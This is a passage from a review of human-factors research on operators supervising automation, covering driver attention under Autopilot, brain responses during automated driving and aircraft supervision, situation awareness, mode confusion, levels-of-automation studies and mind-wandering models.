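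The objection therefore counts more against the word "complacency" than against the finding. People in the constant-reliability groups did miss more failures, which a safety engineer has to deal with whether or not the participants were at fault. Outside the laboratory, investigators use the word even more loosely. Aerossurance describes a British rail inquiry that found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005. Those workers risked being struck by a train, and no automated display was involved. In one near miss, a team had walked back along a line safely before lunch while trains were running, and assumed they could do it again afterwards.

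### Where drivers look when the car steers

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 occasions when highway drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed. The drivers' glances away from the road were longer while Autopilot was on than after they switched it off. With it on, they looked less often at off-road places relevant to driving. Their most frequent off-road glances were down or towards the centre of the dashboard, and 22 per cent of those lasted more than two seconds, in which time a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 60 metres.

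Glances at the road lasted about as long with Autopilot on as with it off, so the drivers did not make up for longer glances away with longer glances ahead. But the drivers chose when to turn Autopilot on and off, and they may already have been behaving differently when they were about to take over. The comparison therefore cannot show how they would have looked around if someone else had decided when Autopilot was on.

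A change in where drivers look doesn't always mean they are paying less attention to the road. In simulated bends, people looked further ahead when the car steered itself than when they steered, but they still tracked points on the road in much the same way. Unlike looking at a telephone, looking further round the bend keeps their eyes on the road. Drivers need to see where the car is about to go when they are steering, but can look further ahead when they are only supervising.

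### Measuring how the brain processes a signal

Researchers often record electrical activity from the scalp to find out whether people process a signal they have seen or heard. The brain's response to a single tone is only a few millionths of a volt, and other brain activity largely hides it. If experimenters play the tone many times and average the recordings from the moment each tone starts, the unrelated activity tends to cancel out, leaving an *event-related potential*.

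Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, measured two parts of this response. The *N1* is a negative peak that researchers associate with early perception. The *P3* is a positive peak that reflects later processing, in which the brain works out what kind of event occurred. They looked for the N1 over the front and centre of the scalp, between 75 and 150 milliseconds after a tone, and for the P3 further back, between 250 and 400 milliseconds after it. A larger peak generally suggests that a person devoted more attention to that stage. But sleep, caffeine, alcohol and motivation can also change the P3, so a smaller one does not always mean that the task reduced attention.

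*Alpha waves* are a continuous brain rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second, so researchers can measure them without playing a tone. Researchers once took strong alpha activity to mean that part of the brain was idling, but many now think it helps to suppress unwanted input. Gouraud and colleagues cite experiments in which alpha increased when people had to ignore part of a scene, and others in which it increased when people turned their attention inwards. Alpha also rises as people become less vigilant, so a researcher can't tell from an increase alone whether an operator is shutting out the display or getting sleepy.

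### Does automation weaken drivers' responses to sounds?

Solís-Marcos and colleagues wanted to know whether automation affects attention within minutes, before fatigue builds up. They started from an experiment by Mark Young and Neville Stanton, who gave drivers a visual side task. As the level of automation rose, drivers spent longer looking at the side task for each correct answer. Young and Stanton concluded that attention had become less efficient, perhaps because attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. A simpler possibility is that drivers took their time because they had less to do. Measuring brain responses to sounds avoids this ambiguity, because the measure doesn't depend on how long drivers choose to look at something.

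Twenty people aged 22 to 34 who had never used automated driving drove a simulator along a two-lane country road. Each did six drives of five to six minutes, three by hand and three with the car controlling its own speed and steering, at 70 km/h, at 120 km/h and at a speed the driver found comfortable. The researchers told the drivers that the automation was not fully reliable and to monitor it at all times. Occasionally the car drifted slightly in its lane, and the driver could correct it or wait for the system to do so.

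During five minutes of each drive, a tone sounded every second. Four in five tones were low, and the drivers ignored them. The rest, about 60 per drive, were high, and the drivers had to respond to each by pressing a button on the steering wheel as quickly as they could. The order of the drives varied between people, and nobody had three automated drives in a row.

The drivers found the automated drives less mentally demanding, and their P3 responses to the high tones were smaller during those drives. Neither automation nor speed had a significant effect on the N1. Taken at face value, this means that the drivers' brains registered the tones normally at first but processed them less afterwards. The P3 result is surprising, because an easier main task should leave more attention for a second one. In earlier experiments with tasks such as video games, making the main task easier did increase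 the brain's response to side tones.

The evidence is fairly modest. The P3 difference (*F* = 5.18) has a *p* value between .03 and .04, not far below the usual threshold of .05. Early perception may still have been affected, even though the N1 effect was not significant. The researchers calculated that twenty people were enough to detect large effects, so the study could easily have missed a small one. They also suggest that N1 changes may take longer to develop than their short drives allowed.

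Automation did not make the drivers worse at the tone task. They responded correctly to more than 98 per cent of tones in every condition, and their average reaction times stayed between 363 and 377 milliseconds. The task may have been too easy for a modest loss of attention to affect performance. The drivers also did not rate themselves as sleepier in the automated drives. Over the six drives, the P3 also shrank steadily and the drivers reported becoming sleepier, whatever the mixture of manual and automated driving. This suggests that automation and time spent on the task affect the P3 separately.

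In *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, Van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018) played sounds to people who were sitting in a stationary simulator, being driven by an automated car, or driving themselves. They measured the *frontal P3*, a brain response towards the front of the scalp that occurs when an unexpected sound catches a person's attention. It was largest when people were stationary, smaller when the car drove itself and smallest when they drove. In the study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, by contrast, people responded more strongly when driving manually than with automation.

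The two results may be compatible, because the experiments measured different responses. Solís-Marcos and colleagues recorded a response to tones that people were expecting and had to act on. Its size depends partly on how much effort people put into the task, and they may have put in less once the car was driving. The frontal P3 depends more on whether a surprising sound can interrupt what someone is doing, which may be harder when they are driving by hand. If so, automation could make drivers easier to distract with an unexpected sound and also lead them to put less effort into a routine listening task. The automated systems differed too, since one study used partial automation and the other used a car that drove itself. To tell which difference matters, a study would have to measure both responses in the same drivers.

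People in the self-driving car responded less to sounds than people who were stationary, even though they had no steering to do. Being driven evidently takes up some attention. Designers who want to use a sound to call the driver back can therefore usefully compare responses in a self-driving car with those of stationary people as well as manual drivers. Someone in a self-driving car might respond better than a manual driver but still less strongly than a person with nothing else to attend to.

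### Brain responses to a machine's mistakes

The sounds in both of these driving studies had nothing to do with the road. For an operator, the signal that matters is usually a mistake by the machine, and the brain has a well-studied reaction to mistakes. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes a sharp negative wave over the front and centre of the scalp about 80 milliseconds after people press the wrong button, even when nobody tells them they were wrong. One explanation is that the brain compares the movement it has just ordered with the correct one. Supervising operators have ordered no movement, so their brains cannot make this comparison.

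Laboratory studies have found similar responses in people watching another person or a machine make an error. In an earlier study by Bertille Somon's team, the P3 was smaller when a machine made the error than when a person did. Somon, Campagne and colleagues then tested supervision in a more realistic setting in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (2022), with a version of the obstacle-avoidance simulator that Gouraud's team also used. Eighteen people watched an aircraft choose whether to pass to the left or right of an obstacle. Over two days, they judged 300 of these choices, 40 per cent of which were wrong.

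Each time the aircraft announced its choice, the simulation froze. After a second, the participant clicked to say whether the choice was correct, and could take as long as they needed. The freeze gave everyone the same information and enough time to use it, so the experiment mainly tested how people processed a signal, not whether they looked at it in time. Participants judged 97.6 per cent of the choices correctly, and their accuracy was no lower at the end of the sessions than at the beginning.

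Errors produced a weaker late positive response than correct choices between about 530 and 610 milliseconds after the announcement, the opposite of what Somon and colleagues had expected. Their main analysis did not find the early negative response to errors that laboratory studies had reported. A further test at the usual time and place did find it, with an average peak of −3.17 microvolts for errors and −2.47 for correct choices. This is weaker evidence, because they ran the test after the main analysis had not found the response.

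Somon and colleagues found a clearer sign of error detection in *theta* activity, a rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second that increases when people monitor their own actions. Theta was stronger about 160 to 450 milliseconds after errors. Surprise may not fully explain this, because the aircraft was wrong so often that errors were hardly unusual. In a virtual-reality study they cite, theta also increased when an avatar made mistakes, even though it made them 70 per cent of the time.

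Somon and colleagues compared the first and last two blocks of each session and found that theta activity fell over time, significantly for errors but not for correct choices. Participants also became sleepier and more bored, and their average sleepiness rating rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale. Alpha activity was lower at the end of the session during the first half second after an announcement. It was higher only later in the response, and only after correct choices. Somon and colleagues had predicted an overall increase as people tired. If tired supervisors were simply shutting out more of what they saw, alpha should have risen more consistently.

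The fall in theta might mean that people were monitoring the aircraft less closely. Or, as Somon and colleagues also suggest, the participants might have learned to judge its choices with less effort, which would explain why their accuracy didn't fall. We can't tell which explanation is right from the recordings, because the analysis included only choices that participants judged correctly. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about how the brain responds when an operator misses a machine's mistake.

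The participants' accuracy was similar to that of the people in the 1993 study who only had to monitor. Errors in Somon's experiment were also frequent enough to give participants good reason to keep checking. Gouraud and colleagues cite research by Tom Manly's team in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common. On that evidence, the mostly reliable autopilot in the drone experiment is harder to supervise than a system that is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

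## What happens to operators' understanding of the system?

An operator can look at the right display, register what it shows and still not know what the machine is doing or why. Eye trackers and brain recordings are poor at detecting this. They can show that a pilot looked at a number on the autopilot panel, but not whether the pilot read it as an angle of descent or a rate of descent. Researchers therefore mostly assess understanding by asking operators.

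### Freezing the simulation

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hides the displays and asks questions at all three levels of situation awareness. The experimenter can then mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the state of the simulation when it stopped. Asking people how well they understood the situation is less useful, because people who have misunderstood something usually don't know it.

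In their driving study, Avetisyan and colleagues asked three questions about each of six traffic scenes and gave one point for each correct answer, for a maximum score of 18. It is hard to ask about one level without giving away another. In the pedestrian scene described earlier, the comprehension question listed "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street" among its possible answers. Someone who had missed the pedestrian could learn from this list that there might have been one, and guess. A correct answer about meaning therefore doesn't prove that the person saw what the answer depends on.

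General knowledge can also produce correct answers. An experienced driver knows that people standing at the kerb often want to cross, and may correctly say that a pedestrian wants to cross without having watched that person. A wrong answer doesn't always mean poor understanding. Air traffic controllers under heavy workload seem to pay less attention to some aircraft so they can keep track of more important ones, so a controller who can't give the altitude of a distant aircraft may have set priorities well. Operators may also not bother to memorise a value they can read from a display in half a second, and a test that hides the display penalises them for this.

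The choice of questions matters most in research on automation, because an operator has to understand both the process and the machine that controls it. Endsley lists the two separately in a presentation on the out-of-the-loop problem. If an experimenter asked only about obstacles, a drone operator who knew where every obstacle was but not why the drone was turning would get full marks.

### Understanding lost while the facts remain

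In 1995, Endsley and Kiris published an experiment in which people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. They varied how much control the person kept. In schemes like this, the machine may only offer options at the lowest level of automation. At a higher level, it carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest it decides alone. Eventually the expert system failed and people had to make the decisions themselves.

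Operators had lower situation awareness with automation, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness and recovery better than full automation did. Reported workload did not change consistently with the level of automation, so a difference in effort is an unlikely explanation.

Endsley and Kiris considered three other explanations. People may have become less vigilant or too trusting, the automation may have changed the feedback they received, or they may have started processing information passively instead of actively. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the last was the most likely. People planning a route have to compare the alternatives and so learn why one is better, but when they only check a recommendation, they can agree with it without making the comparison.

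Avetisyan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that passive operators can lose comprehension while remaining aware of basic information. If people knew the basic facts as well as before but understood them less, weaker perception can't be the whole cause of their poorer understanding. The pattern also fits the conclusion about passive processing, because people who had stopped watching should have known fewer of the facts.

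But equal scores on the basic questions are weaker evidence than a measured loss would be. People may still be able to answer questions about simple facts after a modest loss of attention, while harder questions about meaning reveal the loss sooner. People may also have picked up a fact just before the freeze, too late for it to help them follow events. Researchers often cite a 1993 experiment by Carmody and Gluckman alongside this one as another case in which automation reduced comprehension.

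### When automation improved understanding

Four years later, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found the opposite in an experiment with thirty participants. Their paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the work of controlling a system into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. It defined ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, by assigning each function to a person, a computer or both.

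Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. University students watched boxes of different sizes and colours move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so whoever was in charge had to choose which to eliminate first.

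Of the three kinds of freeze question, only those on comprehension showed significant differences between levels. These asked about the priorities of the tasks and how far each had been completed. Students understood the situation better at the four levels that did not leave the selection to them alone, including full automation, than they did under manual control or at any other level. Two pairs of levels show this most clearly, because within each pair only the selecting changed hands:

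| Level of automation | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Support | Person and computer | Person | Computer | Poorer |
| Automated Decision Making | Person and computer | Computer | Computer | Better |
| Rigid System | Computer | Person | Computer | Poorer |
| Supervisory Control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better |

Kaber and Endsley explain this by workload. Students who had to select as well as monitor and generate options may have had too little time to take in the targets. The 1999 paper also reports lower workload when the computer did the selecting. This explanation is plausible because the task had more boxes than anyone could handle, and it may account for the difference from Endsley and Kiris, whose participants reported no consistent change in workload. Handing over a decision may leave a person time to follow events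 when a task is overwhelming, but may just remove a reason to think about the task when it is manageable.

If students had lacked time to perceive the targets, as this explanation assumes, they should have done worse on the perception questions, but those showed no significant difference. The experiment may have been too small to find one. It measured awareness in two of each student's four ten-minute trials, with three freezes in each. That makes 180 freezes altogether, or only 18 per level if they were spread evenly over the ten levels.

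Better understanding didn't guarantee better recovery either. In the other two trials, the automation failed three times and the student had to work manually for a minute. Recovery was worse after Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, two levels of automation at which students queued targets in advance for the computer. Automated Decision Making was also one of the levels with the best comprehension. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students were concentrating on future targets and ignored what was happening at that moment, including the failure. Someone can evidently know the priorities and progress of a set of tasks and still respond slowly when the automation fails.

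### Which mode is it in?

The questions in that experiment were about the boxes, but pilots of highly automated aircraft more often describe trouble understanding the automation itself. They ask what it is doing, why it did that and what it will do next. Many of these problems involve *modes*, the different states in which a system can operate.

Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares an aircraft's modes with those of a universal remote control. You press the power button to turn on the DVD player, but the remote is in television mode, so the television goes off. You pressed the button you meant to press, and it worked as designed. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, calls this a breakdown of the human-machine system rather than simply a human error or machine failure. It happens only when a person has lost track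 of the mode and the device responds differently to the same input in different modes.

The consequences are more serious in an aircraft. Suppose the same dial sets the descent angle in one mode and the vertical speed in another. The pilot wants to descend at 3.3 degrees and enters 33, but the autopilot is in vertical-speed mode, so the dial sets a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 880 feet a minute, so it would take almost three and a half minutes to lose 3,000 feet. At 3,300 feet per minute, it would take 55 seconds. Endsley lists this kind of confusion between descent angle and descent rate as a possible factor in the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg.

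The pilot in this example is alert and involved in the flight, having made a decision, put a hand on the control and perhaps checked that the digits were correct. Attention still matters, because if the panel also shows the current mode, the pilot might catch the mistake by looking again. But a pilot who is sure of the mode has little reason to look. Misunderstanding can therefore reduce attention as well as result from a lack of it.

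Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, brought together two studies of how airline pilots use the flight management system, a core system of cockpit automation. The first collected pilots' experiences in service, and the second was an experiment on their model and awareness of the system. A pilot's *model* is what the pilot believes about how the system works in general, and *awareness* is knowing what it is doing now. A pilot who never learned that a setting behaves differently in a certain mode would make the same mistake as one who knows this but thinks the aircraft is in a different mode, so the error alone doesn't show whether the pilot's model or awareness was at fault.

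A later paper in the same report takes its title from a pilot's question, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" A simple remote control changes mode only when someone presses a button, so its user only has to remember what they did last. More autonomous systems can change mode themselves. For example, an autopilot set to climb to 10,000 feet switches from climbing to holding its altitude when it reaches that height. The pilot must then keep track of the machine's actions as well as their own, and may have to rely on a small change on a display. *Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about the current mode. An *automation surprise* happens when the system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected, often because they were confused about its mode.

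Woods argues in the report's opening paper that badly fitted technology tends to add new demands when people are already busiest. A pilot may have little trouble keeping track of modes during a quiet cruise, when there is time to study the display. But if air traffic control changes the route during descent, the crew must reprogram the computer while slowing down, watching for other aircraft and preparing to land. In such a case, the crew loses understanding because it has too much to do, whereas the passive navigators in the 1995 experiment lost it because they had too little part in the decision.

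Automation can also hide a change in the process itself by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, and the pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

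A 1999 review by Funk and colleagues found that the two biggest factors in accidents and incidents involving automation were inadequate understanding of the automation and automation whose behaviour was difficult to see. The finding comes from cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often pilots misunderstand the automation on flights that end normally.

### Does more automation generally cost understanding?

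The experiments of 1995 and 1999 had conflicting results, so researchers needed a way to compare them. In 2014, a team led by Linda Onnasch published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A system has a higher degree if it does more of a given stage of the work or takes over later stages. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or administer it through a pump. A machine that does all four has a higher degree of automation than one that only draws attention to the symptoms.

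The team was testing what it called the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the prediction, more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works properly, but make performance worse when it fails, with much of the decline caused by a loss of situation awareness.

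For each experiment, the meta-analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by the results people achieved. They treated results as tied if the difference wasn't statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

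| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the operator took the task back | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages match the prediction, but the result for situation awareness is the least secure of the relevant results. Awareness fell as automation increased in five experiments, showed no relationship with automation in four, and rose in two. Tau was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and +0.60 in Endsley and Kaber's. The average was only just significant in a one-sided test, which tested only for a loss of awareness. A two-sided test would give a *p* value of about .10, above the usual threshold of .05.

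The meta-analysis also defined situation awareness broadly, including both answers to freeze questions and errors such as following wrong advice or failing to act when the automation gave no warning. Poor understanding could cause those errors, but so could misplaced trust or not looking. If researchers count missed failures as lost awareness, they can't use that lost awareness as independent evidence of why people missed them. The average is therefore evidence about automation and awareness in this broad sense, but little evidence about comprehension alone.

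In the analysis, the harm seemed greatest when automation moved from helping people analyse information to selecting actions for them, which suggests a place to stop automating. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. The proposed reason is that people who choose their own actions understand the situation better and can use that understanding when the automation fails.

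This explanation has less support than it first seems to. The −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure performance after the operator took the task back. Three of the six measured awareness, and only one of those found a loss. Endsley and Kaber's result also contradicts the explanation, since their students understood more when the computer did the selecting. Choosing for oneself may still help people recover in some other way, such as by keeping them practised at making the decision.

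### The challenge from the control room

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They compared manual work with three degrees of support from a computerised system that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The crews had to handle a valve that failed to close.

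More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that their results did not support the lumberjack model and that the model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test. Their most serious objection is that the model predicts what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in this experiment the automation kept working while the plant's valve failed. A system designed to help with faults should help in that situation. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether improving normal operation made performance during failures worse.

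They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important different plant measurements were at a given time. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues suspected that the scores partly reflected general knowledge of the plant, and would have preferred freeze questions about current values.

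This objection is only partly convincing. The same crews worked with different degrees of automation, so general knowledge that stayed the same can't easily explain why their scores improved as automation increased. Knowing which measurements matter in a situation is also part of comprehension, while knowing whether a valve is open is closer to perception, so the experiment may have measured understanding that freeze questions about values would miss. But the support system may simply have pointed operators to the important measurements, in which case the better scores would show that they had read its guidance.

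Another objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning had eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a drop in performance when the automation failed. That would weaken their finding of no difference, but not the improvement in awareness, which they did detect. They also gave little weight to the operators' own ratings, which Wickens and colleagues thought deserved more attention. These ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the model predicts.

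The ratings and the awareness scores needn't contradict each other. The crews may have felt more removed from the work while still knowing which measurements mattered. If so, their involvement fell without a drop in comprehension, although the ratings cover several out-of-the-loop problems and so don't measure involvement alone.

The disagreement is partly about how to study complex work. In an earlier reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that researchers can use experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what they find. Woods had similarly warned in 1993 that simple laboratory problems may leave out parts of how people solve real ones.

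Realistic studies, however, can miss effects that a laboratory study would find, because scarce experts and expensive simulators limit the number of crews, and many things change at once. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked evidence from real operators, and they say it is an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies in complex workplaces. For now, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that understanding falls as automation increases. It better supports the narrower claim that people can lose understanding when all they have left to do is accept the automation's decisions. It also shows that people can gain understanding when automation relieves them of an excessive load.

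More recent research on drivers doesn't settle the matter. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined studies of partially automated cars to resolve mixed findings on how hard drivers have to work, where they look and how often they take up other activities. Those measures cover attention and part of what researchers mean by involvement, but they don't show whether a driver who is looking at the road knows what the car is about to do.

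## How could one effect produce the next?

A driver who looks away from the road for longer may also lose track of what the car is about to do, and looking away could be the cause. But losing track of what the car is doing could also make the road seem less worth watching, or an easy drive could weaken attention and understanding separately. Researchers have proposed causal explanations of all three kinds, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong.

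### The serial account

The simplest explanation is that a less involved operator looks at the displays less often, misses a signal and so can't work out what it means. Gouraud and colleagues argue similarly that perception guides the two higher levels of situation awareness, so a failure of perception affects both. They give the example of the Airbus crash near Strasbourg where, by their account, the units for the descent appeared on the selection button but not on the display, and the pilots did not make the usual checks. If this explanation is right, the pilots misunderstood the descent because they had not noticed which units were selected.

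This account is almost certainly right that people rarely understand a change they have neither perceived nor inferred. But it also claims that less involved operators understand less only because they perceive less, which could be wrong. If this claim is true, operators who notice a change should understand it equally well whether or not they are involved in the task, and making signals easier to notice should fully restore understanding. Endsley and Kiris's findings count against the claim, because their passive navigators seemed to keep the basic facts but understood less.

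### The cascade model of inattention

Smallwood (2011), in *Mind‐wandering While Reading*, describes readers whose eyes keep moving over the words while they think about something else. In his *cascade model of inattention*, the reader's attention first turns inwards, so they process the words less thoroughly. As a result, they understand the sentences less well and build a poorer *situation model*, their running picture of who is doing what and why.

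A good situation model normally helps keep a reader's attention on the text. When the model is poor, the reader's attention drifts more easily, they process the next words even less thoroughly, and the model gets worse. This loop is the main difference from the serial account, which ends with a failure to understand.

Gouraud and colleagues apply the same loop to operators. A pilot thinking about dinner might only partly notice a change of mode. The aircraft's next moves and the numbers on the display then make less sense to the pilot, whose mind wanders again more easily.

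Two testable predictions follow from the model. Early lapses should do more harm than late ones, because more of what follows depends on them. Improving people's understanding should also make their minds wander less, even if nothing else about the task changes.

### What the reading experiments found

*When attention matters* (Smallwood, McSpadden and Schooler, 2008) tested the first prediction with a detective story in which the villain uses a pseudonym. The story was Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Red-Headed League*, according to *Reconsidering the Mind-Wandering Reader*. The researchers checked whether readers' minds were wandering during the passages about the false name, and tested whether they had worked out what was going on.

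Lapses did the most harm early in the story, as the cascade model predicts. Successful readers were also less likely to be *zoning out* (mind wandering without noticing it) when the text revealed a clue about the villain's identity. *Mind wandering in reading* adds that zoning out predicted poorer comprehension, but *tuning out* (mind wandering and being aware of it) did not. People who know their minds have wandered may be able to make up for it.

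Mind wandering also interfered with the readers' situation models independently of how well they recalled facts from the story. This is another problem for the serial account, because readers who can recall the facts must have taken them in. It is also a slight problem for the cascade model, which begins with poor processing of the words.

Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012) propose that inattention comes in degrees, from weak to deep, and that different levels of processing can disconnect from the text separately. To measure this, they put errors in stories, ranging from errors in single words to errors in the plot, and recorded which ones readers missed. A reader in a weak lapse might still notice a misspelt word but miss a contradiction in the plot. An operator in a similar state could read every number correctly and fail to see that two of them contradict each other.

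Eye movements provide evidence for the first step of the cascade. Attentive readers look longer at rare words than at common ones. In *Eye movements during mindless reading*, this difference was smaller when readers' minds were wandering, and they also looked at each spot for longer. The experiment had only four readers, though each read a whole book.

*Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 datasets and compared 11 measures of eye movement. Only two differed reliably during mind wandering, when readers skipped more words and looked at each word fewer times. Mézière and colleagues also examined their own recordings of 56 Finnish speakers reading a novel. During mind wandering, a word's length and rarity had less influence on whether people skipped it, and people were less likely to go back to a long word they had passed over.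 Mind wandering and shallower reading seem to go together, although the recordings don't show which came first.

People whose minds wander more tend to understand somewhat less of what they read. *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension* (Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues, 2022) combined 73 correlations from studies with 3,926 participants and found an average of −0.21. Squaring that figure suggests that differences in mind wandering account for about 4 per cent of the differences in comprehension. The correlation mostly reflects differences between people, so it can't show which came first in any one reader. Bonifacci and colleagues doubt that a one-way cascade fully explains the correlation. They suggest that a weak working memory, a dull topic or a difficult text can both increase mind wandering and reduce comprehension.

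### Does poor understanding make the mind wander?

The best evidence for the loop comes from an experiment that changed what people knew. In *Mind Wandering during Film Comprehension*, 108 people watched *The Red Balloon*, which lasts about half an hour. Some had first read a short story that gave away the plot, and the others had read an unrelated story of the same length. Those who knew the plot reported less mind wandering, and theirs decreased during the film while the other group's did not. The benefit appeared only in people with at least an average interest in seeing the film. But viewers reported only the mind wandering they noticed, so the minds of those who knew the plot may have wandered just as often, with fewer of the lapses noticed.

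In all four studies in *Mind wandering during first- and foreign-language reading* (Klimovich, Rouet and Richter, 2026), people who knew fewer words in a foreign language than in their own had more wandering thoughts when they read in the foreign language. Two of the studies also had enough people with similar vocabularies in both languages to analyse, and those people showed no significant difference between the two.

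In three of the studies, Klimovich and colleagues also asked whether people had let their minds wander on purpose. When weak vocabulary impaired readers' basic grasp of the text, the extra mind wandering was unintentional. In the one study where readers could still follow the text at a basic level, it was deliberate, perhaps because they felt that continuing wasn't worth the effort. An operator who finds an automated system baffling might likewise lose concentration unintentionally or decide to stop trying to follow it.

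Even if the loop exists, it may cause little of the harm. In *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty*, people read texts at five levels of difficulty. Mind wandering rose steadily as the texts got harder, although the researchers had expected it to be most frequent during very easy and very hard texts. Their analysis attributed 88.5 per cent of difficulty's effect on comprehension to the difficulty itself and 11.5 per cent to the mind wandering it produced. This split is only an estimate, because an unmeasured factor could have caused both mind wandering and poor comprehension.

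Experiments have had mixed results on whether making words harder to perceive increases mind wandering. *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes* found that it did, in both reading and listening. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, hard-to-read text lowered people's motivation but affected neither mind wandering nor comprehension.

### Does the cascade apply to supervision?

In some supervision problems, a change of mode is much like the villain's false name in the detective story, because it may appear only briefly and alters the meaning of what comes after. The 2008 experiment also showed the story one word at a time, so readers couldn't reread it. *Mind wandering in reading* treats this as a limit on what the experiment shows about ordinary reading, but it makes the task more like supervision, since operators often can't replay what a process was doing a minute ago.

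Other tasks don't require operators to keep track of what happened earlier. The drone operator's obstacles came in separate clusters, so someone who missed one cluster could start afresh with the next. The cascade should do little harm in such a task, but much more on a flight where a mistaken belief about the mode can last for half an hour. If early lapses turned out to be equally harmful in both kinds of task, researchers would have reason to doubt that the cascade was responsible.

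A story also supplies new information constantly, whereas a quiet flight may supply almost none. *Driven to distraction* (2018) found that film viewers' minds wandered more when the previous 15 seconds had contained fewer changes in the situation. That suggests the mind of an operator watching a steady process would wander more than a reader's. But Anders, Buder and colleagues found this pattern only in a narrative film. In an educational film, minds wandered more at the boundaries between events. Change may hold people's attention only if they are following a story that connects its events.

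The loop might also run differently for an operator than for a reader. A reader who has lost track of a story can finish it without anything going wrong, but an operator who understands the process poorly will sooner or later see it do something unexpected. Surprises and alarms tend to attract attention, so the operator's attention may recover, though perhaps only when little time is left to work out what happened.

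### Competition for working memory

*Working memory* holds the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind and use at one time. For the operator at the drone screen, it might hold the direction of the last turn, the position of the nearest obstacle and when the drone should turn back. The 2017 review itself proposes that unrelated thoughts take up this space. The operator then has too little left to combine new readings with old ones, and situation awareness falls.

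Gouraud and colleagues suggest two ways supervision could make this worse. The vigilance decrement may reduce the working memory available, and complacent operators may devote less of it to the task, leaving a gap that unrelated thoughts quickly fill. But freed attention doesn't have to go to unrelated thoughts, since Casner and Schooler's pilots used some of theirs to think about the rest of the flight.

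In this account, unlike the serial one, an operator can see a signal clearly and still lack the capacity to work out what it means. The account predicts that mind wandering comes before poor performance and does the most harm when a task requires people to hold several things in mind. Showing the last turn on the screen should therefore help an operator whose mind is wandering more than an attentive one. As evidence of the order, Gouraud and colleagues cite a memory experiment in which mind wandering preceded poor performance from one trial to the next.

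Reading research supports this account less well. If the task and unrelated thoughts compete for working memory, harder texts should reduce mind wandering. Klimovich and colleagues describe one experiment in which students' minds did wander more during easy texts on topics they had ranked low, but several others in which difficult texts increased mind wandering. A rival theory is that unrelated thoughts arise when people fail to control their attention, and that hard tasks make such failures more likely. The two theories are compatible if a failure of control lets in unrelated thoughts, which then use up working memory.

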